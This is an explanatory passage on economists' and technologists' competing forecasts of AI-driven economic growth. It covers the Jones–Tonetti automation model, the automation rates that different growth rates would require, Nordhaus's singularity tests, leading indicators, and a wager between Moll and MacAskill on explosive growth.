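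Jones and Tonetti's equations can accommodate this argument, because the ceiling set by human tasks rises as those tasks disappear. If labour's share of income is stable and there are no other sources of productivity growth, income per person grows at

$$g_y = 0.5\% + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve. Turning the equation around gives the pace of automation that a growth forecast requires.

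| Growth in income per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 14.8% |

The historical pace of automation is 1.7 percent in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. At σ = 0.3, growth of 10 percent would therefore require the whole economy to automate about four times as fast as it has since 1950, and considerably faster than the computer industry has. Within AI research, however, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon, which now takes about four months, automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. If automation moved at even a tenth of that speed in sectors such as health care and construction, growth would be explosive.

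### Where the two camps part

Different expectations about AI explain only part of the disagreement about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey that asked economists and AI experts to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030. They still predicted growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may start with different beliefs about how the world changes, which could explain why they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree.

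Jones and Tonetti differ from Bayesian Investor most clearly in how quickly they assume essential work will stop needing people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect several decades to pass before machines can care for a confused patient with dementia overnight or rewire a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. The pace of automation in such work would show which view is closer to the truth long before automation had much effect on GDP.

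Statistics on the whole economy are harder to interpret. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. If information technology were taking over production, productivity growth should speed up, capital should earn a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

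More recent figures are similar. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who saw no sign in October that AI was raising productivity growth. But capital's share of income has changed more. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it was 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, then rose to 42 percent by 2023. At the pace since 2000, capital would not receive all income until about 2170. Even a steady share wouldn't rule out an acceleration, because in their central simulations growth speeds up while capital's share stays near 37 percent.

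Spending on computers is ambiguous for the same reason. In Jones's slides, information technology's share of the economy stays between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025, while the price of computing collapses. Taken alone, a stable share suggests a σ near one, which would favour explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ is much lower, and capital's share holds up because machines keep taking over new tasks. Telling the two explanations apart would require a more reliable count of automated tasks than the existing one, which comes from a chatbot.

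AI Frontiers proposes several indicators that could change sooner. If AI can handle only tasks with clear measures of success, copywriters' wages should fall relative to those of nurses and electricians. If it is learning harder work too, the gaps between occupations should narrow. Adoption in health care would show how much regulation matters, and patents per research dollar would show whether AI is making discovery cheaper. In May 2026 these indicators were more consistent with the sceptics' view, with fewer than 10 percent of firms using AI in most sectors. But people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s might have predicted the same for that date.

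The two camps have also agreed on a test of their views. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager between Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, joined by three others. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level as of a year earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The odds are four to one, which favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent and Moll if it is below. Moll would win even if growth reached 12 percent, which is far faster than he and Imas think likely.
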